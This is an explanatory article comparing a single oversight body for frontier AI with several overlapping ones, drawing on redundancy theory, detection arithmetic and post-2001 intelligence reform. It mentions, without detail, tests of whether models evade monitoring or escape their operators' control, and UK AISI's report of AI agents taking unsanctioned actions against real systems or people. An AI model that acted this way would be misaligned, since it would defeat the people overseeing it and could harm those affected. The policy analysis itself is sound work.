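# One Body or Several for Overseeing Frontier AI: Redundancy, Coverage and Information Sharing

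## Oversight bodies for frontier AI and what the dispute is about

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the companies that develop them. Since 2023, several governments have set up organisations to test these models, some legislatures have placed duties on the developers, and private groups have begun testing models by agreement with the companies. Any such organisation outside the developer's chain of command is an oversight body. As of December 2026, there are many oversight bodies, and their tasks partly overlap. The dispute is over whether having several bodies catches more dangers than a single body would, or wastes scarce experts and scatters what they know.

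Suppose a developer trains a model that can find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Whether anyone outside the company notices depends mostly on whom the company gives access to the model. The US Commerce Department runs a model-testing centre, called CAISSI since autumn 2026, and by May 2026 all five major American developers had agreed to give it early access to unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. They take part voluntarily. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the models that companies choose to submit. A private evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, may get access for a few days.

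A body that discovers a problem in a model may lack the power to make the developer fix it. CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, can tell the company and other parts of the government what it found. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, its agreements with developers exist for sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that UK AISI can publish a finding but cannot make a company change its model. The European Union's AI Office can impose fines, but the EU AI Act leaves testing to the developer and does not require third-party involvement. In the United States, outsiders could not tell in August 2026 which test result would hold up a release. Wang (2026) reported in *White House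 finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the framework, its metrics or the date on which companies would start using it.

### The functions of oversight

Oversight consists of at least five jobs: setting rules for developers, testing what models can do and whether their safeguards hold, receiving reports when something goes wrong, investigating what happened, and enforcing the rules. Investigators need access to people and records, and enforcers need the power to order a change, impose a fine or stop a release.

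Proposals for governing AI often give these jobs to different bodies. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) analysed five American proposals by asking why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. Under Zero Trust AI Governance, a 2023 framework from three civil-society organisations, Congress would write new rules on AI uses, federal agencies would enforce existing laws, and independent auditors with full access would monitor systems after release. OpenAI's 2023 statement of its approach to frontier risk kept nearly all of the work inside the company but brought in outside testers, including the organisation since renamed METR.

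Oversight arrangements vary in two separate ways: how many bodies do a given job, and how many jobs a given body does. The EU's AI Office receives reports of serious incidents from developers of the most capable models and can fine those developers, but it hires outside help with testing. METR holds one of these contracts, for methods of assessing whether a model might escape human control. In Britain, government testing of frontier models is concentrated in UK AISI, which does not enforce any rules. The country's binding AI provisions are in two statutes, on online safety and crime, that place no duty on developers of general-purpose models. South Korea placed binding assessment duties on developers in 2025, but the only Korean channel for reporting serious AI incidents that Schwab and colleagues found runs to the financial supervisor and covers only financial companies. A country with exactly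 one body for each job could still have five bodies, and much would then depend on the handovers between them.

### Overlap, duplication and gaps

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. In GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), fragmentation means that more than one federal agency is active in the same broad area of national need and that there is room to improve the service. Overlap means that agencies have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Duplication means that agencies engage in the same activities, or provide the same services, for the same beneficiaries. GAO places the three on a continuum because fragmentation and overlap can be early signs of duplication.

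GAO's definitions need slight rewording for AI oversight, which concerns risks and developers rather than the beneficiaries of a welfare programme. Overlap means that two or more bodies have mandates that partly cover the same risks or developers. Duplication means that they do the same task for the same purpose. Fragmentation means that several bodies divide a task among them, whether or not their parts overlap. This definition omits GAO's clause about room for improvement, because including it would settle the dispute by definition. Consolidation means merging mandates into one body that is responsible for the whole task. A coverage gap is a risk or developer that no body is responsible for monitoring.

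GAO accepts that several agencies may be appropriate where the federal task is large or complex, a point it repeats in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). It objects to overlap that nobody manages. For instance, thirteen federal agencies work against consumer scams with no common strategy and no joint effort to collect data on how widespread scams are. GAO recommended that the FBI lead a shared strategy but did not recommend a merger. Because GAO has a statutory duty to look for duplication and counts the savings from removing it, its acceptance of multiple agencies deserves some weight.

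The word "redundancy" is used loosely. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012), a paper on military planning, distinguishes four kinds according to whether units with the same task are alike or different, and whether the person in charge uses everything they produce or only the best result.

Blanken and Lepore call an arrangement true redundancy when the units are alike and one success is enough, as in a military network that sends one message along several parallel paths. They call it expanded capacity when the units are alike and their output adds up. The United States, for example, entered the Second World War with five armoured divisions and eventually had 16. Portfolio diversification combines the output of different units, as when Germany used both fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns against Allied bombers. Mission overlap also uses different units,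 but any one of them would be enough. Their example is the American nuclear force of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles.

All four have counterparts in AI testing. Two laboratories provide true redundancy if they run the same biology test on the same model, so that an error at one does not hide a danger. They provide expanded capacity if they divide a queue of models between them. An official who combines a written test and an experiment on human novices into one estimate is using a portfolio. If an alarm from either method is enough to stop a release, the arrangement is mission overlap.

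The military cases are easier in one respect, because a commander can see that a message has arrived. An official who holds one report of a dangerous capability and one clean report cannot tell which is right. The first may be a false alarm, or the second may have missed a real danger. Redundancy can also grow for reasons unrelated to performance. Blanken and Lepore attribute the Thor and Jupiter missiles of the 1950s, two nearly identical programmes that the Air Force and the Army ran side by side, to each service's wish to expand.

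An invented case with three bodies and four risks shows how the terms differ.

| Risk | Body A | Body B | Body C | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making biological weapons | Runs a standard test on each new model | Runs the same test on the same models | – | Duplication |
| Cyberattacks | Tests attacks on commercial software and power grids | Tests attacks on power grids and military networks | – | Partial overlap |
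| A model that escapes its operators' control | – | – | Tests whether models evade monitoring | One body only |
| The same fault in several developers' models | – | – | – | Coverage gap |

The table has five entries for four risks, so on average more than one body watches each risk, but no body watches the risk in the last row. Adding a fourth body that copied A's biology test would raise the average, and merging A and B would end the duplication, but both would leave the last row empty. Moving B's biology testers to that risk would cover it without new staff, but would end B's second check on biology. That check is useful only if B catches mistakes that A makes.

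The empty row corresponds to a real gap. None of the legal texts that Schwab and colleagues examined creates a body to combine incident reports from different developers, so none of their twenty jurisdictions has a body responsible for failures that become visible only across several models.

Gaps in oversight can arise even where an agency arguably has the power to act, because agencies sometimes disclaim authority, as Gersen (2011) points out in *Designing Agencies*. The US Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases, in a case that reached the Supreme Court, and the Food and Drug Administration for many years said the same about tobacco. Gersen suggests that a rational agency may stay out of a field that is controversial or that would bring it into conflict with other agencies. If he is right, the number of bodies that could claim authority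 over a risk does not reliably indicate how many are monitoring it.

### The main bodies in December 2026

- CAISSI, in full the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026. It also writes guidance, and NIST is taking comments on its latest draft until February 2027. Three of its senior officials were due to move to the White House, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
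- The National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence agency, belongs to both the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community, and NIST lists both among CAISSI's partners in developing and carrying out evaluations. Its natural share is the national-security side of testing, some of it in classified settings.
- UK AISI tests what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards hold, without a statutory mandate. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.
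- The EU AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and can fine them.
- US state authorities work under state law. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents".
- Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models before release under voluntary arrangements. They report that access is inconsistent.

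### Testers without powers

The separation of testing from enforcement extends well beyond these bodies. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They read laws, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026 and recorded the 144 public bodies named in them. Governments created only 31 of these specifically for AI. Another 84 are older bodies that later received a formal AI mandate, and 29 are older bodies whose work covers AI without one. The largest groups are ministries and departments (53) and sectoral regulators (33).

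Nine of the 144 are dedicated AI regulators by a generous count, since five of them (UK AISI and the Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes) have no enforcement powers.

Of the 144 bodies, 48 percent have enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 purpose-built for AI do: the EU AI Office, two Emirati authorities and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in the legal texts, of which only six are in binding law and only two apply to the company that built the model. Ninety provide for self-assessment.

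These figures cover only formal powers, not staff, budgets or skill. Formal powers can also understate influence. A Japanese interviewee told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The sample leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models, and all defence and national-security instruments. A count of institutions also cannot show whether countries with more of them catch more dangers. The survey does show that in most of these jurisdictions a tester who finds something alarming has to persuade another organisation to act, a weakness that adding a second tester would not fix.

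### Three positions and four disagreements

There are three competing positions on how to arrange this oversight. Advocates of overlap want several independent bodies whose mandates partly cover the same risks, so that one may catch what another misses. Advocates of consolidation want one body that has the experts and the information and is accountable for the result. Others would keep many monitors and add a coordinating body that collects their findings and assigns follow-up without replacing them. GAO's advice on scams is close to this third position.

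People disagree, first, about whether several bodies would make the same mistakes. An extra body helps only if it catches something the others miss, and bodies that use the same tests or depend on the same developer for access may all fail from one cause, which engineers call common-mode failure. People also disagree about how a second body would affect effort. A rival may keep an overseer diligent, or each may free ride, doing less because it expects the other to do the work. A third dispute is whether one body or several would better resist capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it watches or a political patron.

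The disagreement about information is over whether a finding reaches somebody with the power to act on it. The disagreement about workload is over how few people can test these models, how much of their time false alarms take, and how often developers have to report the same facts. The answers need not all favour the same position. For example, someone who expects independent testers to find more dangers can still want a single enforcer, because testing and enforcement are separate jobs.

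## The case for several bodies with overlapping mandates

The standard defence of overlap in government comes from the political scientist Martin Landau, who wrote when most students of public administration regarded duplicated work as waste. *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (Landau, 1969) opens with a flight on which the rudder developed a fault. The pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau observed that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system", and he thought this explained both its reliability and its adaptability.

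He then turned to offices and agencies. In a passage reprinted in *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, a post on the defence-procurement blog Acquisition Talk, he argued that nobody could detect the errors of an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". When one unit does a task alone, there is no second result to compare with its own. Another post on the blog, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable*, gives the example of rocket launches. The US Defense Department was paying one supplier more than $400 million per launch on average, and learned that the price was excessive only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

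Landau also argued for running rival units when nobody knows the right method. He wrote that a plan put into effect is an experiment, and an experiment needs controls. Managers should therefore pursue several competing strategies at once and keep them separate. Managers who economise by settling on one approach too early are, in his words, organising "as if we 'know' when we do not".

Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, argued that the leaner an organisation is, the more easily one failure brings down the whole. For example, Chrysler had eliminated its parts inventory to save money, and a strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. Landau and Chisholm wanted independent experts to search a programme for the failures that could destroy it and to add redundancy only at those points, as Boeing did when it gave the 747 three inertial navigation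 systems. They also accepted that, beyond some point, additional spending on reliability costs more than it is worth.

### The arithmetic of independent detection

Suppose that a model has a dangerous capability and that n bodies examine it. Each body detects the danger with probability p, so each misses it with probability 1−p. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance that all n bodies miss is (1−p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1−p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one body detects the danger is everything else:

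P(at least one detects) = 1 − (1−p)<sup>n</sup>

For p = 0.6 the results are as follows.

| Number of bodies | Chance that all miss | Chance that at least one detects | Gain from the last body added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.936 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.0256 | 0.9744 | 0.0384 |

This is the simplest case of a result that Landau took from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable components. In Landau's summary, arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability, so the cost may be manageable. Strictly, only the chance of failure changes geometrically, because each new body multiplies it by 0.4. The chance of detection rises by less with each new body and passes 99 percent only with the sixth.

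Redundancy helps most when a process has many steps that must all succeed. As Acquisition Talk points out, a process with 100 steps, each 99 percent reliable, succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time. If every step had an independent backup of the same quality, each step would fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the whole process would succeed about 99 percent of the time.

The formula for detection holds only under six conditions:

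- Every body examines the danger. A body that has no access to the model, or no mandate for the risk, has p = 0 and adds nothing. In a coverage gap the chance of detection is zero however many bodies there are.
- All the bodies are equally good. This condition is easy to relax, by multiplying their separate chances of a miss. A body with p = 0.6 and a weaker one with p = 0.3 together detect the danger 72 percent of the time.
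- The bodies err independently. If the second misses exactly what the first misses, the chance of detection stays at 0.60.
- A new body leaves the others as good as they were. It may not, if the others free ride on its work or if it hires away their experts. A single body that pooled everyone's staff and reached a p above 0.84 would beat two bodies at 0.6.
- One detection is enough. Somebody with the power to act has to receive the finding in time and believe it.
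- False alarms cost nothing. A body that called every model dangerous would have a perfect p of 1.

The formula is also hard to apply because nobody knows p. A missed danger goes unnoticed until it does harm. But two independent bodies can compare their results to estimate how much both have missed, which is a mathematical counterpart to Landau's point about comparison. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

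Suppose body A finds 30 flaws in a model's safeguards, body B finds 24, and 18 flaws are on both lists. A found 18 of B's 24, which suggests that it detects about 75 percent of all flaws. If its 30 flaws are 75 percent of the total, there are about 40. Together the two bodies found 36, so about four remain. Working alone, A could not have told from its list whether it had missed ten flaws or none. The estimate also assumes that the two bodies' findings are independent. If both tend to find the same easy flaws, their lists will overlap more and they will underestimate how many remain.

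### Bendor's test on public transport

Landau had offered little evidence from real agencies for his argument. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985), a book on redundancy in government, supplied some. It was based on three American case studies he had reported in *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980). Bendor expected rival planners to search harder for alternatives, and overlapping operators to keep a service running through more kinds of disturbance.

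The San Francisco Bay Area had a bus agency and a separate rapid-rail district whose services overlapped. Two long strikes stopped the buses, and mechanical trouble and labour disputes disrupted the trains. Because the two organisations were almost completely independent, a failure in one did not impair the other, and the two together were more reliable than either alone.

Bendor's comparison was Washington, D.C., where bus and rail were under unified management. The system did better than he expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. Its weakness was that for several years top managers apparently saw their mission as finishing the railway, and they gave the old and ailing bus system too little support and attention. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself saved money, although cutting bus routes that ran parallel to the railway saved several million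 dollars a year.

The rival planners were two regional agencies in Minneapolis–St. Paul that put forward competing designs for a transit system. Their rivalry drew public attention to the basic choices and gave the state legislature time to think. It also made planners less likely to settle on an answer before they began. No participant had envisaged the final design, so the benefit went beyond picking the better of two plans. However, planning became excessively personal, a problem Bendor thought rules of due process for such contests would reduce.

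These cases suggest that overlap is useful only if operators are independent enough that one can fail without causing the other to fail, and if rivals have rules for handling their disputes.

Three cities are a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides the number of agencies. Washington, for example, had good engineering. A bus strike is also easy to notice, so passengers can take the train instead, but the public cannot see that an overseer has missed a dangerous capability. The Minneapolis–St. Paul case is closer to AI testing because the second agency there changed what decision-makers knew. Bendor concluded only that people had placed far more confidence in public monopolies than the evidence warranted.

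The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake put the Bay Bridge out of use. Many Bay Area commuters still arrived on time because the rail tunnel running parallel to the bridge had "huge and underused capacity", according to Access Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake*. An auditor looking for savings the year before might have counted that capacity as waste, and might do the same with a second group of AI testers in any year when it found nothing new.

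### Intelligence agencies after 2001

Intelligence work resembles AI oversight more closely than transport does, because intelligence agencies look for dangers that are rare and hard to see. American reformers have also argued at length about whether to merge these agencies. In 2004 Congress adopted many of the 9/11 Commission's proposals for overhauling the intelligence system. The new law created a Director of National Intelligence with some authority over the budgets and staff of 16 agencies.

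In *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006), O'Connell examined the structure of the intelligence agencies together with the structure of the congressional committees that oversee them. In *Intelligent Oversight* (2009), she described how the decentralised and redundant agencies were becoming more unified, while Congress had largely left its own arrangements unchanged. In each chamber, the appropriations, armed services and intelligence committees all held significant power, and none was the primary overseer.

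O'Connell cites Landau and Bendor on the benefits of such redundancy, because one committee may notice what another overlooks. But she also warns that each committee may leave the work to the others, and that members of Congress sit on several committees and struggle to give any of them enough time. In the formula, a second committee whose members are overstretched may have a low p. O'Connell thought it unclear how much the 2004 changes would improve the agencies' work, so the reform is not evidence that unification succeeded or failed.

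Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, attacked the reform. He argued that once people know how an attack happened, they can easily pick out the missed clues and are tempted to blame the structure of the agencies. In the passage that Memex's *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report* quotes, he listed other explanations, none of which a reorganisation would cure: bad luck, the enemy's skill, and the difficulty of protecting an almost infinite array of targets.

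He also objected to the effect of centralisation on dissent. Posner connected the Commission's wish for a unanimous report with its preference for central control. In a review quoted by the legal blog The Key Monk (2004), he wrote that people who prefer "centralized, pyramidal governance structures to diversity and competition" have little regard for dissent. The danger is that if a centralised intelligence service rejects an analyst's unpopular reading of the evidence, the analyst has nowhere else to take it.

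Posner's book *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) made the case at length. The Hoover Institution, which co-published the book, summarizes it as arguing that the Commission and Congress exaggerated the benefits of central control and neglected the relevant scholarship. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, took a gloomier message from the book. He concluded from it that the country had probably already reached the limits of what it could do to prevent serious surprise attacks, and that reforms might solve some problems while making others worse. Posner defended existing agencies but also proposed adding one, a domestic intelligence service separate from the FBI.

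Posner's argument is a stronger case against merging bodies than for creating new ones. In a later book, *Uncertain Shield* (2006), he wrote that "most intelligence failures are not failures of organization". The CIA's *Review Uncertain Shield* quoted the line and agreed with it, but complained that it left open what the real problems were and whether anyone could fix them. If Posner is right, reformers should expect as little from splitting one AI testing body into three as from merging three into one.

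The failures of the period are awkward for advocates of overlap too. *Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) discusses a miss, the failure to prevent the 2001 attacks, and a false alarm, the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein still had weapons of mass destruction. Both occurred before the 2004 law, when the agencies were numerous and redundant. This shows that many agencies can share an error, which the formula assumes cannot happen, though it does not show that a single agency would have done better.

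### Overlap as a check inside the executive

Landau and Bendor valued overlap for its reliability, while the law professor Neal Katyal values it as a restraint on power. Katyal was lead counsel in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), in which the Supreme Court rejected President Bush's military commissions. He thought Congress had largely stopped checking the president, either by passing open-ended laws or by passing none. *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (Katyal 2006) therefore proposes checks between parts of the executive branch as a second-best remedy.

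Katyal's proposal begins with agencies in partial competition, "with overlapping jurisdictional mandates". Officials who have similar duties but work in separate agencies develop different viewpoints and have to defend them to each other. His examples are the State and Defense Departments in foreign policy, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission in competition law.

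Katyal did not think overlap would work alone. Officials also need enough job protection to expose wrongdoing without fear of retaliation. His model was the State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets employees anywhere in the world send a disagreement to the top of the department, and he noted that people who used it often won promotion. Agencies also need someone neutral to settle their disputes. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel settled legal disputes, but it also advised the president, and Katyal argued that nobody can do both jobs fairly. He wanted to give the disputes to a separate Director of Adjudication, whom the president could overrule. Finally, he would require agencies to report to Congress, so that outsiders had the information they needed to check them.

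Katyal's scheme thus requires much more than creating two agencies and letting them compete. All its parts also sit under one president, who can override the adjudicator and appoints the heads of the rival departments. Other scholars pressed him on this kind of difficulty in replies to his longer essay, *Internal Separation of Powers*, published by the *Yale Law Journal*. These included one by Christopher Yoo on whether dialogue between agencies could serve as a new separation of powers, and one by Elizabeth Magill on whether process can cure substance.

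In AI oversight, Katyal's reasoning would favour placing testers in separate chains of command, so that an official who wanted a model released could not silence them all with one order. The Commerce Department's testing centre and the National Security Agency answer to different cabinet secretaries but to the same president. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and private evaluators are outside that chain. By Katyal's logic, a foreign or private tester is therefore a stronger check on an American administration than another American agency would be, though whether spreading testers among more patrons prevents capture is a separate dispute.

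### Why the argument might fit frontier AI

Landau recommended rival strategies when nobody knows which one is right, as is the case with AI testing. METR is still developing methods for the EU, and NIST is still revising its guidance. If a government now chose one method and gave it to one body, a clean result would show only that this method had found nothing. Two bodies using different methods could at least discover that their results disagree. One might ask a model plain questions to get help with an attack, while the other gave it tools and a week to work. If only the second approach exposed the danger, officials would learn that the model was dangerous and that the first method had missed it.

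The other reason is that a miss may be irreversible. A city that builds the wrong transit line can build another. If a model helps somebody release a new pathogen, better tests for the next model will not undo the harm. The formula shows how the size of the harm affects the number of bodies worth paying for. Let q be the chance that a given model carries the danger, and L the loss that detection would prevent. With n bodies already at work, one more is worth its cost if that cost is less than

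q × L × p(1−p)<sup>n</sup>

If p is 0.6, q is one in a thousand and the loss is $100 billion (all invented figures), a third body is worth up to $9.6 million per model and a fourth up to $3.84 million. If the loss were $1 trillion, both values would be ten times as large. The value of each extra body shrinks by a constant factor, but the possible loss has no obvious ceiling, so someone who fears catastrophe can justify several bodies that would be too expensive for an ordinary risk.

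An advocate of consolidation can accept this calculation and argue for spending the money on one larger body. To match two independent bodies that each catch 60 percent of problems, that body would have to cut its misses from 40 percent to 16 percent. More staff might achieve this if the misses came from haste, but they would help much less if the misses came from a blind spot in the method, because the new recruits would apply the same method. The single body could run two methods itself, and this is the best reply to Landau. But in Bendor's Washington case, managers responsible for two modes of transport neglected the less prestigious one for years, which gives reason to doubt that a single body would maintain both methods.

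The engineering comparison is weakest on measurement. Landau and Chisholm described how a military and civilian advisory group, set up in 1952, wanted electronic equipment tested for thousands of hours under stress, so that weak parts would fail before production began. From such tests, engineers learn how often a part fails and can work out how many backups it needs. AI overseers have no comparable record of catastrophes. They can partly substitute for one by planting known faults in a model and counting how many each body finds, but the resulting estimate applies only to the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant.

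### Overlap by accident

Engineers decided where to put the backups in Landau's airliner, but overlap between government agencies is seldom planned that way. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, the law professor Doran (2011) asked why Congress creates so many programmes with the same purpose. GAO had just counted more than one hundred federal programmes for surface transportation, 82 for teacher quality and 80 for local economic development. Doran assumed that Congress does not ordinarily weigh the merits of redundancy or choose it for its own sake. He traced the pattern to the committee system, which produces it "by accident rather than by design".

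Congressional committees have overlapping jurisdictions, and each wants to protect and enlarge its own. A new programme helps a committee do this, even if a similar one already exists under another committee. Committees also have procedural powers, such as blocking amendments on the floor and dominating the conferences that reconcile House and Senate bills. A majority that would prefer a single programme therefore finds it hard to get one.

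If Doran is right, existing overlap may not give the protection that the formula predicts. A committee protecting its jurisdiction has no reason to ask whether the new agency will make different mistakes from the old one, or whether the risk that most needs a second check is getting one. The Thor and Jupiter missiles, which Blanken and Lepore traced to rivalry between the armed services, fit the same pattern.

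An arrangement that arose by accident can still be useful, and Doran did not claim otherwise. The Bay Area's two transit operators protected commuters from strikes regardless of why they were set up. Doran found that the committee system lets legislators use duplicate programmes to hand out favours to constituents and interest groups, but also encourages them to specialise, which improves the information available to Congress.

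Some division of authority is also deliberate. *The Statutory Separation of Powers* (2019), another article in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that Congress builds checks and balances between agencies into its statutes, partly to keep any one faction from dominating. It also warns that legislators struggle to set the right balance in advance and that the balance they choose is unstable.

Doran considered two reforms. The first was for Congress to submit more decisions to outside experts, as it did when it closed unneeded military bases. He preferred the second, which was to trim the committees' procedural powers but leave their jurisdictions in place. This would encourage redundancy when legislators design programmes and discourage it when agencies carry them out. Applied to AI, his distinction would favour having several bodies devise and criticise tests over having several send developers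 the same questionnaire or issue rival orders. But it would not support having a single tester if the aim were to catch errors in how a test was run.

When governments assign AI to existing ministries and regulators, as they had done with 84 of the 144 bodies that Schwab and colleagues counted, the process resembles the one in congressional committees, although those committees did not create most of today's AI overseers. Each body keeps its existing remit, so mandates accumulate in fields that already had a regulator. A fault shared by several developers' models is outside all of these remits, and there may be no body watching for it. Advocates of overlap who follow Landau and Chisholm would have to start with the failures that could do the most damage and check whether a second body is watching for each.

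## The case for one responsible body

Advocates of consolidation worry most that once somebody notices a danger, nobody will be in charge of the response. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report on the September 2001 attacks made this case in *How to Do It?*, its chapter on reorganising the government. The commissioners kept asking witnesses, "Who is the quarterback?" Agencies were doing their jobs, but in each missed opportunity the commissioners reviewed, no official could draw intelligence from every agency, assign tasks and follow them up. They quoted an old comment on Pearl Harbor that partly blamed the failure on responsibility "so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost".

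For frontier AI, the argument is that one body would receive everything that testers, developers and whistleblowers reported about a model. Its staff would deal with the same few developers for years and learn how each one works. After a failure, legislators would know whom to question. An official with an alarming test result could not assume that another agency was handling it.

Having all the reports in one place matters because some dangers become visible only when someone combines several weak signs. The detection formula 1 − (1−p)<sup>n</sup> leaves this out because it assumes that each body, on its own, either detects a danger or misses it.

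Suppose one model in 100 would escape its operators' control if it could, and each of three warning signs is four times as likely to appear with such a model as with a safe one. One body finds that the model is unusually good at getting round restrictions, another has a report of an odd incident, and a third has heard from an employee that the developer skipped a check. The odds of danger start at 1 to 99, and each sign multiplies them by four. A body that knows of one sign would put the chance of danger at about 4 percent (odds of 4 to 99). A body that knows of all three would put it at about 39 percent (64 to 99), provided the signs are independent. If officials act only when the chance is above 25 percent, they would act only if one body knew of all three signs.

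A coordinator with all three reports would reach the same figure, but advocates of a single body doubt that the coordinator would receive them. The Commission observed that intelligence officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

The commissioners also thought there were too few experts to go round. In 2004 the CIA housed two centres that analysed terrorism, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Homeland Security each had a unit, and the FBI was building up its own analysts. The Commission saw a small pool of analysts and linguists spread across these five offices, though Landau might have counted them as five chances to catch an error. It also saw that all five made demands on the same collectors, such as the National Security Agency.

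### A supervisor with bank-style powers

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, proposes to oversee AI companies in the way that governments oversee banks. A bank supervisor does not have to open a formal investigation or wait for a breach of the rules. Supervisors can

- read internal documents and risk assessments;
- interview employees at every level and observe meetings;
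- ask for more data when something puzzles them;
- evaluate a new product before it goes on the market;
- give informal advice, require changes or delay a launch.

To apply this to AI, a legislature would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. If a report worried the supervisors, they could ask about a particular system and read documents on what it can do. At first they might mainly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If the supervisors found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

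These powers would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Supervisors could learn of a dangerous model while it was still in-house, without waiting for the company to offer access, and the same office could block its release.

Wills acknowledges that supervision has drawbacks. Companies can pay far more than governments, which encourages supervisors to defer to them. Officials with wide discretion may use it arbitrarily or too zealously, and companies may be unsure how to comply. The supervisor's access to company secrets would make it a target for hackers. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim is important enough to justify the discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills argues that frontier AI is such a case.

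The argument is about what powers a supervisor needs, not how many supervisors there should be. American banks, for example, answer to several. But some of the drawbacks would grow with each additional supervisor. Every new body with access to a developer's secrets is another place they could be stolen from, and a company that seeks informal advice from three offices may get three different answers. It is harder to judge how the number of supervisors affects the risk of capture, because if a single supervisor came to defer to the industry, there would be no second one to object.

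### Safety institutes as licensing regulators

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a campaign group, goes further. It would turn government AI safety institutes, such as UK AISI, into independent national regulators that issue three kinds of licence:

- A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train. The application would include plans for reducing risk and for shutting the system down.
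- Cloud companies and data centres capable of more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second would need a compute licence. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were.
- Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

The limit for data centres is low compared with the limit for models. A data centre running at 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second would need just over three years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The compute licence would therefore cover many sites that could not train such a model quickly on their own. The limit may be this low because a developer could combine several sites.

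Some prohibitions would apply to models of any size. Developers could not build systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their assigned environment or improve other AI systems. They would also need a robust argument that a system would not use its dangerous capabilities. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue offenders under criminal law. A board within the regulator would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

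Under this design, testers would not have to persuade someone else to act, a weakness Schwab and colleagues found in most jurisdictions. But developers now give UK AISI access voluntarily, and they might give less to an institute that could delete their models. Officials who had licensed a model would also have a reason to defend that decision when new evidence cast doubt on it.

A government could give enforcement to one body and still have several testers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organisations to assess developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". If two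 licensed assessors disagreed, it would be clear who had to decide what to do.

### Unity of effort after September 2001

The most prominent precedent for consolidation is the American security reorganisation of 2002 to 2004. It began with the Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 agencies and 200,000 employees, according to the political scientist Amy Zegart. The 9/11 Commission then proposed a National Intelligence Director to manage the 15 intelligence agencies it counted.

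The Director of Central Intelligence was already responsible for managing the other intelligence agencies, along with running the CIA and advising the president. The Commission found that no recent director had done all three jobs well, and that managing the other agencies was usually the one neglected. The director had little control over their budgets and could not dismiss most of their leaders.

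The Commission also wanted a National Counterterrorism Center that would both analyse intelligence and plan operations. It gave the example of a suspected terrorist travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. After the National Security Agency discovered the trip, the centre would work out who the traveller was and where he might go next. It would then assign tasks to the CIA abroad, Homeland Security at the borders and the FBI, and stay responsible for the case as it developed. An agency head who objected could appeal to the National Security Council and the president.

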